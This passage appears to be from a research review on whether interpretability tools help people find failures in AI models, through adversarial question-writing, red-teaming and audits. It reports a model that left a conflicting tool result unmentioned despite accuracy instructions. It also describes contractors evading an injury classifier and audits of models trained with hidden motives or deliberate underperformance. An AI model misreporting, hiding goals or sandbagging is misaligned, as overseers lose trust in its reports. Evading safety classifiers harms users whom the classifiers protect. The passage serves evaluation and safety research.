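In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released similar tools for a language model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A second language model wrote the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests.

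Transluce's interface, Monitor, uses these descriptions. A user asks the model a question, and Monitor groups the most active or influential neurons by theme and shows what they have in common. The user can then suppress a group and run the question again.

The best-known demonstration used a question that many models got wrong in 2024, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. Llama answered 9.11. Monitor showed that neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses were active. Both associations fit the mistake, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce's researchers suppressed such neurons, the model answered correctly.

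A writer can test this explanation by asking the model to compare 312.8 and 312.11. If the model is treating the numbers as dates or verses, it should do better on this pair, because no calendar has 312 months and no book of the Bible has 312 chapters. If it still fails, it may simply be ignoring the decimal point and comparing 8 with 11. It may also be reading the numbers as software versions, since version 9.11 comes after version 9.8. These tests don't require access to the model's internals, although looking at the internals suggested them.

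One user found a similar explanation for a counting error. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce* (2024), the founders' announcement, the user described asking Llama how many "rs" were in "berry". The model answered zero. Monitor showed neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The model answered two when the user suppressed those neurons.

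This appealing explanation is based on only one word. Two is also a natural guess for the number of times a letter appears in a short word, and suppressing neurons can change an answer for reasons unrelated to their descriptions. An easy test would be to ask about "the letter r" instead, which should improve the model's answers across many words if it had confused letters with rupees.

The descriptions can mislead. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers usually judge a description by how well it predicts when the neuron will be active. A description can pass this test by naming something that only tends to accompany what the neuron responds to, and may then fail on different data. This matters especially for writers of adversarial inputs, because their questions are deliberately unusual.

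### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe the model's whole internal state at a given point, rather than one neuron at a time. The most prominent is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original numbers from the description alone.

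Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the training can't reward accuracy directly. It rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After some initial practice at summarising text, the pair scored between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

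One of the case studies comes close to a reasoning error. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

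They checked this account with an *attribution graph*, a separate technique that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", active while the model read the problem, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

The model's arithmetic was right, but it failed to report that the tool's result conflicted with its answer. A writer could test whether the model ignores the tool because it already has an answer. If so, it should accept a false result when the calculation is too long to do without the tool. Giving the model longer and longer problems, each with a false tool result, would show the length at which it starts to accept the false result.

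Descriptions of a model's internals can also help researchers find faults in its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so that word wasn't the cause. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

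### How far to trust the translations

Some of the NLA's descriptions are false. When the model was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA described the preceding text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. False claims about the text remained common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

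A person can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction doesn't prove such claims, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about its role. The evidence that descriptions improve with training doesn't fully answer their objection, since it comes mainly from tests of whether descriptions contain known information, such as a user's occupation.

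Changing the activation and checking the output is a stronger test. In the couplet, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, which shows that the activation affects the choice of rhyme. The other attempts may have failed because the plan is spread over several words or layers, or because the reconstruction is imperfect.

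Šekrst and Geld's preferred example of such a test uses a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a feature for Texas that became active before Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld add that even this test doesn't remove every doubt, because the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model.

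These tools are well suited to writing adversarial two-step questions, such as one that requires a model to identify a state and then recall its capital. If the model gets the question wrong, its answer may not show which step failed. A tool that displayed the intermediate result would show this, so the writer would know which step to make harder.

The *J++ lens* is meant to display such intermediate results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present it in *Circuits Updates* as an early result. It builds on a method that estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later output. That method averages the estimates over a large amount of text and uses the average to translate activations into words. Some text gives very noisy estimates, so the J++ lens groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely discards the groups that work badly.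 In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

In the NLA cases described here, researchers used the tools to explain odd behaviour they already knew about, not to write new questions that a model would get wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides the nearest measure of how well the tools find a hidden cause. Researchers trained a model to have a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator with an NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The exercise tested whether the investigator could find a hidden motive, not a flaw in reasoning.

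Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. The reasons given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) include a concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If this continues, writers who work only from outputs will have less information about how models reason.

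Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tool used to get ideas for adversarial inputs can be less reliable than one used for safety monitoring, because a wrong idea only leads to a failed attempt. Explaining why a model failed requires a much more reliable tool.

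### Who can look inside

For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, normally only its developer and people the developer gives access to can use gradients, neuron activations or NLAs. In 2024, a reader of Transluce's announcement asked how its tools could work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

Anyone can use these methods on open models. Anthropic has released its NLA code and trained NLAs for several of these models. The website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of NLAs and another of the J++ lens on Qwen3.6-27B. A writer can try either in a browser without programming.

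NLAs also take a lot of computing power, which limits their use even for people who have the model's weights. Training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the trained NLA writes hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens per description, describing every token of a 2,000-token answer would take 600,000 tokens. A writer would have to pick a few points to examine, such as the token just before a wrong answer.

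If a closed model returns probabilities, a writer can still score each word by removing it and measuring how much the probabilities change. If the model doesn't return them, the writer can remove a word, ask several times and count how often the answer changes, but this takes many more queries.

The other option is to study an open model and hope the questions transfer to the closed one. The Quizbowl results are a reason for caution, since the questions written with gradient highlighting were the ones that failed to transfer to a different kind of system. Modern language models resemble one another more than a search engine resembles a recurrent network, so transfer may be more likely now. The writer can check each finished question on the closed model with only a few queries.

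## Whether seeing inside the model helps the writer

Someone who finds a failure using highlighted words or neuron descriptions might have found it without them, or found others in the time it took to study the display. Testing whether the information helps requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. The Quizbowl project did not make this comparison, because every writer saw the highlighting. Two later studies did, one with contractors who tried to get violent sentences past a classifier and one with crowdworkers who edited hotel reviews.

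### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to build a classifier that would almost never miss an injury in a story (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. The classifier estimated the probability that the fourth sentence introduced an injury, anything from a bruise to a death. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.

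Contractors looked for failures by rewriting these four-sentence snippets and checking the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues timed them with and without a tool that had two features. One feature highlighted important words, measuring a word's importance by the size of the gradient with respect to its embedding, ‖∂f/∂vᵢ‖. This measure is cruder than the Quizbowl score, which estimated the effect of removing the word. The gradient's size shows which words the classifier is sensitive to, but not which changes would lower the score.

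The other feature was a menu of replacement words. When a contractor clicked on a word, a separate language model proposed others that would fit there, and the tool sorted them by how much each lowered the classifier's score. For "sword", the menu listed "blade", "scythe" and "machete".

The table gives the average time per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second row is for a classifier that the team had retrained on the failures found so far, a process called *adversarial training*.

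| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by about a third in the first row and two-fifths in the second, and the intervals don't overlap in either row, so the tool as a whole almost certainly helped. The view of the internals may not have contributed, though, because anyone who can query the classifier could build the same menu of replacements by sorting them using only its scores.

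Ziegler and colleagues published a step-by-step log of one editing session, which suggests that the menu of suggested words accounted for much of the drop in the score. The snippet, about searching a ruined building for bodies, started with a score of 0.67. The writer lowered this to 0.066 in 15 minutes, mostly by accepting suggested words. Adding a clause by hand then raised the score to 0.11. More suggested words lowered it to 0.0059, another manual edit raised it to 0.072, and further suggestions lowered it to 0.0034. The highlighting may have influenced which words the writer clicked on, but the log doesn't record that.

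Later in 2022 Ziegler, under the username dmz, published a reassessment titled *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). It confirms that the team never analysed the features separately. It also puts the speed-up at a factor of two, a little higher than the 1.5 and 1.7 that the published times give.

Most of the contractors' failures were borderline. In one, a woman cuts a man's throat in the opening sentences, and the new sentence only hints that somebody else had done the same the day before. The instructions encouraged this by asking contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious. One of the researchers later used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded and he "died instantly". The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of being injurious. The sentence took about 40 minutes to find and needed several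 passes of word replacement, so dmz guesses that the tool's advantage is much larger for such blatant failures. That is plausible and would again favour the menu, but nobody has timed it.

Adversarial training didn't lower the rate of failures on ordinary stories. Of 2,447 injurious sentences in a random test set, the original and final classifiers each missed two, so few that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. dmz suspects that the classifier had largely learned to recognise signs of the contractors' rewrites. If so, the longer times in the second row are partly due to the classifier having learned the contractors' tactics.

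### Hotel reviews with and without explanations

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of seeing inside the model by giving different groups different aids. Their main target was a version of BERT that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People are about 60% accurate at this task and BERT was 89.8% accurate, so it was evidently using patterns that people don't notice.

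Each of the 173 participants guessed the model's prediction for a review, then had three minutes to flip that prediction by editing the review, with the model's confidence updating on the screen. They could rephrase or change incidental details, such as shortening "My husband and I" to "We", but had to preserve the experience that the review described, so they could not invent rude staff. Participants saw their group's aid on 20 reviews and worked without it on another ten, mixed in with the 20, to test whether they had learned anything they could use on their own.

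One group saw highlighting from LIME, a method that imitates the model in the neighbourhood of a single input. In its usual form for text, LIME makes many copies of the input with random words missing and queries the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that adds up a weight for every word present,

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The best weights are those that minimise

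Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum runs over the copies and π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The weight wᵢ is the word's score. All of this takes only queries.

Another group saw *integrated gradients*, which do require the model's weights. Instead of using only the slope of f at the actual input v, they average it along a straight path to v from a neutral reference input v′:

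scoreᵢ = (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) dt,

where gᵢ(t) is the gradient for word i at the point v′ + t(v − v′). This deals with the flattening that distorts ordinary gradient scores. In the earlier example, the ordinary score credited a decisive clue with only 1.5 points. With an input lacking the clue as the reference, the integral gives σ(6) − σ(0), or 49.8 points, which is correct. It also copes better with redundant clues, because both fade together along the path and share the credit.

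The remaining aid came from a student model. Arora and colleagues downloaded about 13,700 more reviews, recorded BERT's verdict on each and trained a simple word-weighting model to reproduce those verdicts. Its verdicts matched BERT's 88.2% of the time. One group saw words highlighted according to the student's weights. Another saw the same highlighting plus a list of global cue words, the 20 that counted most towards each verdict.

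| Aid | Access needed | Verdicts flipped with the aid visible | Verdicts flipped without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Queries | 15.0% (11.6–18.8) | 12.4% (7.6–18.1) |
| LIME | Queries | 14.4% (10.5–19.5) | 7.7% (4.4–11.3) |
| Integrated gradients | Model's weights | 23.6% (19.4–28.0) | 13.6% (8.2–19.3) |
| Student's highlighting | Queries | 32.2% (27.1–37.3) | 21.3% (15.7–27.4) |
| Student's highlighting and cue words | Queries | 40.6% (32.0–49.6) | 31.6% (23.2–40.8) |

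The cleanest test of whether seeing the model's internals helps is the comparison between the integrated gradients group and the control group. Both groups had the same task and saw the model's confidence live, but the integrated gradients group also saw highlighting that requires access to the model's weights. The highlighting helped somewhat while it was visible, when that group flipped nearly nine more verdicts per hundred than the control group. When it wasn't visible, the group flipped about one more per hundred.

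The most useful aid was based entirely on BERT's predictions and used nothing from inside the model. People who had practised with it flipped more predictions without it than the integrated-gradients group did with their highlighting still on the screen. Much of the benefit came from the cue words. Adding them to the student's highlighting raised the share of predictions flipped by about ten points when participants worked unaided. Unlike highlighting alone, a list of cue words gives people ideas for what to write instead. The Redwood menu did the same, which may be why it seemed to account for so much of the benefit there.

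People followed the highlighting whether or not it helped them. LIME was the only aid that didn't help, yet when participants began by replacing a word, the LIME group chose from the most strongly highlighted fifth of words 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients and 47% for the student's highlighting.

None of the aids made people significantly better at predicting BERT's verdict on a new review either, even though participants had learned some words that shifted its output. Every group was right between 55% and 61% of the time.

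### What neither study tests

Neither task tests multi-step reasoning. Deciding whether a sentence describes an injury mostly requires understanding it, although an occasional snippet also requires combining facts. In one, John promises to text Sara about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and in the new sentence Sara reads a message about snow, which implies that John has succeeded. Ziegler and colleagues didn't time such snippets separately, so we can't tell from their results whether the tool helps people find them.

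Judging whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake is even further from reasoning. People can barely tell the two apart, so when an edit flips the model's verdict, no checker can confirm that the new verdict is wrong.

The student's success probably depends on the task, too. A model that adds up word weights can imitate BERT here because BERT's predictions depend largely on which words appear. For the two-step question about Dallas, a list of influential words would presumably help the writer less than seeing the intermediate answer. Nobody appears to have tested this with human writers. A straightforward experiment would show one group an open model's answers and probabilities, show a second group its intermediate results as well, and count each group's verified failures per hour on two-step questions.

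### Searches for planted behaviour

Recent comparisons on language models come from a different exercise, in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and test whether an investigator can identify it. As in adversarial writing, the hard part is working out what to ask. But the results are only indirect evidence about human writers, because the investigator is usually another AI system, and the behaviour is deliberately added and rarely an error of reasoning.

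Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models, with behaviours such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write varied text openings, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Many commercial chat services don't allow this, so the tool requires somewhat more access than most writers have.

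The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the tools lowered average success by three or four points. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking with simpler secrets, such as a hidden word, where white-box methods beat the simple baselines but the best black-box methods did better.

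In an auditing game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and *probes* (simple classifiers that read activations), the team had classified one of the five correctly. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also flagged harmless models that the opposing team had trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators found it hard to know when to trust the probes. No second team worked without them, so the game doesn't measure how much they helped.

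In an earlier game, which Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights, but it also lacked the training data, which the others could search.

The advantage of black-box methods may depend on how much models reveal in writing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. The more often a model's bias appeared in its written reasoning, the more often a black-box investigator found it (correlation 0.79). If models come to write out less of their reasoning, as Anthropic's interpretability team fears, access to their internals could become relatively more useful.

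### Ideas the writer would not have had

The best argument for looking inside the model is that it can suggest hypotheses the writer would never think of. Checking a hypothesis usually takes a few queries, but thinking of the right one can take hours. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) predicts that tools for tracing outputs back to inputs could help human testers work faster by finding the features responsible for bad behaviour. This is unproven but reasonable, and some individual cases fit it.

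Sheshadri and colleagues tested a model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation. An investigator that could only chat with the model uncovered the hostility in one run out of 16. When the investigator also had a tool that breaks activations into features, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. But two black-box tools led to success in 15.

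Mu and Andreas, who described neurons with logical formulas, give better examples of how seeing inside a model can help a human writer. In an image classifier, a neuron that responded to water of any colour but blue contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole". When they turned the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, a change few people would have thought to try, the label changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake.

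They also found that in their network for natural language inference, the better a short logical formula described a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). The likely reason is that a simple rule about words can't capture a real inference, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably following a shortcut. A writer could therefore look first at the neurons whose formulas fit best. For the image classifier the correlation was positive (0.31), so this wouldn't work for every model.

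Even here, some of the ideas were available without opening the network. The neuron for "nobody", which led to the false contradiction about the ladies cooking, reflects a pattern in the training data. Earlier researchers had already found it by computing the *pointwise mutual information* between words and labels,

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))],

which is high when word w and label c occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" and "sleeping" had the highest values for contradiction. Someone with the dataset and a short program could have written the same adversarial input. Mu and Andreas didn't compare their method with this, or with people who had neither.

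### Cheap queries and misleading explanations

The main argument against relying on a model's internals is that writers can learn so much by testing edits. In the hotel study, participants averaged 7.5 edits per review and so saw the model's predictions on about 225 different texts in an hour and a half. Interpreting a display of the internals takes time away from querying the model, so the display has to be useful enough to make up for the lost queries.

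A bad explanation can be worse than none. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study with 1,150 participants, tested how well people could predict an image classifier's decisions after a short training session. Those who had seen uninformative explanations did worse than those who had seen none. One white-box tool similarly misled the investigator in AuditBench. The tool altered activations to make the target model more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions of faults. The investigator pursued these, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

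Good explanations can help people anticipate a model's errors. Folke, Li and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to assume a model decides as they would. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), they found that highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the classifier made people better at catching its errors. Showing people examples also helped, but less. A writer who assumes the model decides as they would will keep testing inputs that people find difficult, so correcting that assumption could be useful even if the highlighting never points to a specific failure.

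People who can see inside a model can also fix a failure without understanding it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants corrected an image model's mistakes by strengthening or weakening its components. One participant fixed a mistake caused by misleading text in four attempts, without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible. All the participants fixed both their assigned mistakes, so the study can't show whether some tools work better than others.

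Black-box information can mislead similarly. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports a test in which 80 people read models' written reasoning and judged which steps depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, barely better than chance. Nobody reached 50%, and thinking for longer didn't help.

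## The kinds of failure found and how their causes are established

People sort failures into types to learn what a model is bad at. But a type usually describes the question, and a model can get the same question wrong for several reasons, so it takes further evidence to find out which one applies.

### Trivia questions

Wallace and colleagues used logs of the question writers' edits to sort a random sample of 100 Quizbowl questions into six types. Some questions belonged to more than one type, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

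| Type | Share | Example clue | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | Name this self-inflicted method of death | Arthur Miller | Suicide |
| Novel clue | 26% | A critic praised this play for getting the price of eggs right | Not given | *The Little Foxes* |
| Multi-step reasoning | 25% | The "I Have a Dream" speech took place at a building dedicated to this man | Martin Luther King Jr. | Abraham Lincoln |
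| Composing seen clues | 15% | This man died at the Battle of the Thames | Battle of Tippecanoe | Tecumseh |
| Entity-type distractor | 7% | This president appeared in the film *Contact* and played the saxophone on television | Don Cheadle | Bill Clinton |
| Logic and calculation | 5% | This number is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae | Battle of Thermopylae | 450 |

"Composing seen clues" means connecting facts from the training data in a new way. The training data included a question about the Battle of the Thames that mentioned Tecumseh's death there, but now the model had to identify Tecumseh from the battle. The Lincoln question takes an extra step because the solver must first identify the Lincoln Memorial. In the Clinton question, the clue about a film suggests that the answer is an actor.

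Multi-step reasoning, composing clues and calculation together account for only 45% of the sampled questions. Most were difficult because of their wording, a misleading clue or an unfamiliar fact, and not knowing a fact isn't a failure of reasoning.

### Statements about a passage

Nie and colleagues sorted 500 verified failures from each round of Adversarial NLI into six types. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) applies a finer scheme of 40 hierarchical tags to 3,200 verified failures. For example, an item about someone's age gets a tag for numbers and narrower tags below it. The finer scheme's "basic" category merges two of the original types. The percentages in the table are for rounds one, two and three, and an item can have several types.

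| Type | Example of a statement the model misjudged | Nie and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and facts | A biker hit a lamppost; the statement says the lamppost was stationary | 53%, 59%, 63% | 58%, 63%, 64% |
| Numbers | A 1978 film and its 2004 remake share a title; the statement, from 2019, says the film is both 41 and 15 years old | 38%, 32%, 10% | 41%, 39%, 20% |
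| Standard inference (and, not, because) | A politician's brother was a novelist; the statement says the brother was a novelist and a politician | 18%, 21%, 27% | 31%, 41%, 50% (basic) |
| Word meaning | Someone assassinated an editor; the statement says another individual "laid waste" to him | 13%, 21%, 27% | Included in basic |
| Tricky (wordplay, implied meaning) | Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing; the statement says he gave some of it | 22%, 20%, 27% | 30%, 29%, 26% |
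| Reference and names | A crowd chanted a goose's name; the statement says the crowd believed it knew the name | 13%, 20%, 18% | 25%, 29%, 28% |

For round three, the text of Nie and colleagues' paper gives 17% for numbers and 31% for word meaning, which doesn't match the paper's table.

The change of passages explains the fall in numerical items better than an improvement in the target models' handling of numbers does. Wikipedia articles are full of dates, and about 40% of the items written on them still involved numbers in round three. The figure was 17% for news and 3.5% for fiction, both of which writers saw only in that round.

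To find the hardest types, Williams and colleagues compared the average probability each model assigned to the correct label. They concluded that reference was hardest overall, followed by tricky items and those requiring reasoning or outside facts. But the differences are small. The RoBERTa model from round three, the best overall, averaged 0.41 on reference, 0.44 on basic items, 0.45 on tricky items and on reasoning, and 0.52 on numbers. The order also depends on the model, since a smaller BERT model did worse on numbers (0.25) than on basic items (0.40).

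RoBERTa did worst, at 0.39, on items the annotator had marked as imperfect because of spelling mistakes, ambiguity or a doubtful label. Within the reasoning category, it did worst on items the annotator considered debatable. Some of the apparent difficulty is therefore disagreement about the right answer.

### Failures of current language models

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed research on language models and classified the failures in two ways. One is by the kind of reasoning:

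- **Informal reasoning** covers everyday judgement, including judgements about other people. A model may fail to predict what someone would expect to find in a mislabelled container, or report an old value after the text has updated it.
- **Formal reasoning** covers logic, mathematics and code. A model may know two facts but fail to combine them, or get the first digit of a long multiplication right and the last digit wrong.
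- **Embodied reasoning** concerns the physical world. A model may miscount overlapping objects in a picture or give a robot a plan that is physically impossible.

The other classification groups failures by kind. "Fundamental" failures come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks, while "limitations" affect a particular area of use. "Robustness" failures appear when a small edit that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a variable in a program, changes the model's answer.

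Calling a failure fundamental makes a claim about its cause, and the evidence for such claims varies. It is fairly good for the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't infer "B is A". GPT-type models, which learn to predict the next word, had this problem, but BERT, which learns from the words on both sides, did not. Training on reversed versions of facts also helps. The evidence is weaker for counting failures. Song and colleagues list tokenization among the causes, but Uzan and Pinter's letter-counting results don't support this.

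Some older types of failure are clearly less common now. A language model trained on much of the internet can usually recognise a clue without its exact words, and it can recall many more of the facts that Quizbowl authors used as novel clues. Simple sums are no longer a serious obstacle either, since even small models from 2024 could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

Other types of failure persist in a different form. Rewording can still change a model's answer, although the model usually understands both versions. The reversal curse resembles the Tecumseh question, in which the model had to use a familiar fact in reverse. Misleading details still cause errors, as do pictures, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam.

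It is less clear whether models still have trouble combining several facts. Song and colleagues call this a fundamental weakness in their survey, but most of the experiments they cite used models from 2025 or earlier. Leading models now do research-level mathematics, which requires long chains of reasoning, so any remaining weakness must be narrower than they suggest. It may mainly affect models that have to answer without writing out the steps.

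### What writers think went wrong

Asking the person who wrote an adversarial input why it worked may not reveal the cause. Of the 12 writers' explanations that Nie and colleagues published with the items, nine only defend the correct label, without addressing why the model got it wrong. The explanation for the lamppost item, for example, is "Lampposts don't typically move."

The other three do offer a guess about the model. The writer of the Greg example thought the system couldn't detect a significant difference between "some" and "all". This is possible, but the model answered that the passage entails the statement, which is correct in strict logic because anyone who gave all the information also gave some of it. The writer and both checkers read "some" as "some but not all", as people usually do in conversation. The model may have overlooked the word or applied its strict logical meaning.

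Williams and colleagues found that the writers' explanations often contain words such as "probably", "may" and "could", which suggests the writers knew they were guessing. "Think", "know" and "confused" are also common, so the writers may have been imagining how a person would make the mistake. This is risky because people already tend to assume that a model decides as they would.

### What an expert's tag means

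An expert's tags make thousands of failures comparable, but they are partly a matter of judgement. One linguist tagged all 3,200 items for Williams and colleagues, and another tagged a sample of 200. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a broad category applied and 75% of the time on narrower tags. Those figures are flattering because two people who rarely use a tag will agree on most items by both leaving it out. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

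κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose each annotator uses a tag on 1% of items, but never on the same ones. They agree on 98% of items, and chance alone would produce about the same figure, so kappa is roughly zero. The average kappa was 0.34 for broad categories and 0.29 for narrower tags, which statisticians usually call "fair" agreement. The two linguists used 5.6 and 6.5 tags per item on average, but had only 2.8 in common.

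Even perfect agreement on the tags wouldn't show why the model failed. Williams and colleagues applied a tag when a person would need the kind of inference it names to reach the correct label. The tag therefore describes what the question requires, but a model may fail at an earlier step or by doing something unrelated to that inference.

The Thermopylae question is tagged "logic and calculation" because a person has to add 150 to 300, but the model may have failed for a different reason. It answered "Battle of Thermopylae", which isn't a number, so it probably matched the name in the question and never attempted a sum. If so, it would also fail on "This is the number of Spartans at Thermopylae", which requires no addition. Similarly, a model that answers "Martin Luther King Jr." to the Lincoln question may just associate King with the speech. The tag "multi-step reasoning" suggests that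 the model made a mistake between steps, but it may not have attempted any of them.

An annotator who reads the model's working as well as the question can tag what the model did. If the model set up the right sum but got the wrong total, the annotator can reasonably call it an arithmetic error. This still depends on the written working accurately recording how the model reached its answer.

### Changing one thing at a time

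A controlled variant tests an explanation of a failure by changing only the part of the input thought to cause the failure. In 2020 a group led by Matt Gardner proposed *contrast sets*, in which experts make small edits to a test item that usually change the correct answer. A model that ignores the edited part will give the same answer as before and get the new version wrong. The minimal pairs in the 2017 "Build It Break It" contest worked similarly.

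Greg's item could be turned into a contrast set by changing the statement to say that Greg gave *none* of the information, which the passage contradicts on any reading. If the model still answered "entailed", it would be overlooking the word, as the writer suspected. If it answered "contradicted", it would be able to tell some of these words apart, and it would be more likely that it had read "some" in the logical sense.

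Other variants change a detail that doesn't affect the correct answer, so they can show whether a model reacts to it anyway. An edit of either kind can also change something unintended, such as the length of the text or how natural it sounds, so researchers often need a further variant that changes only that.

### The kiwi problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems and called the result GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

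Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many similar problems in training where such a remark called for subtraction. They conclude that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and don't reason formally. Their explanation is a more careful guess than a crowdworker's, but they didn't examine the training data it describes.

Song and colleagues would classify the problem under robustness in mathematical word problems. An annotator following Williams and colleagues would presumably tag it for numbers and addition. Neither label explains the subtraction, and the second would be misleading because both models added correctly.

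**Controlled variants.** Testing models on the same problems with and without the clause shows that the clause lowers their scores. GPT-4o scored 94.9% without it and 63.1% with it. The score of o1-preview, the strongest model tested, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

A solver might reasonably assume that every number in a school problem matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by showing models eight solved problems in which a clause had to be ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse, so these models at least didn't learn from the examples that a number could be irrelevant.

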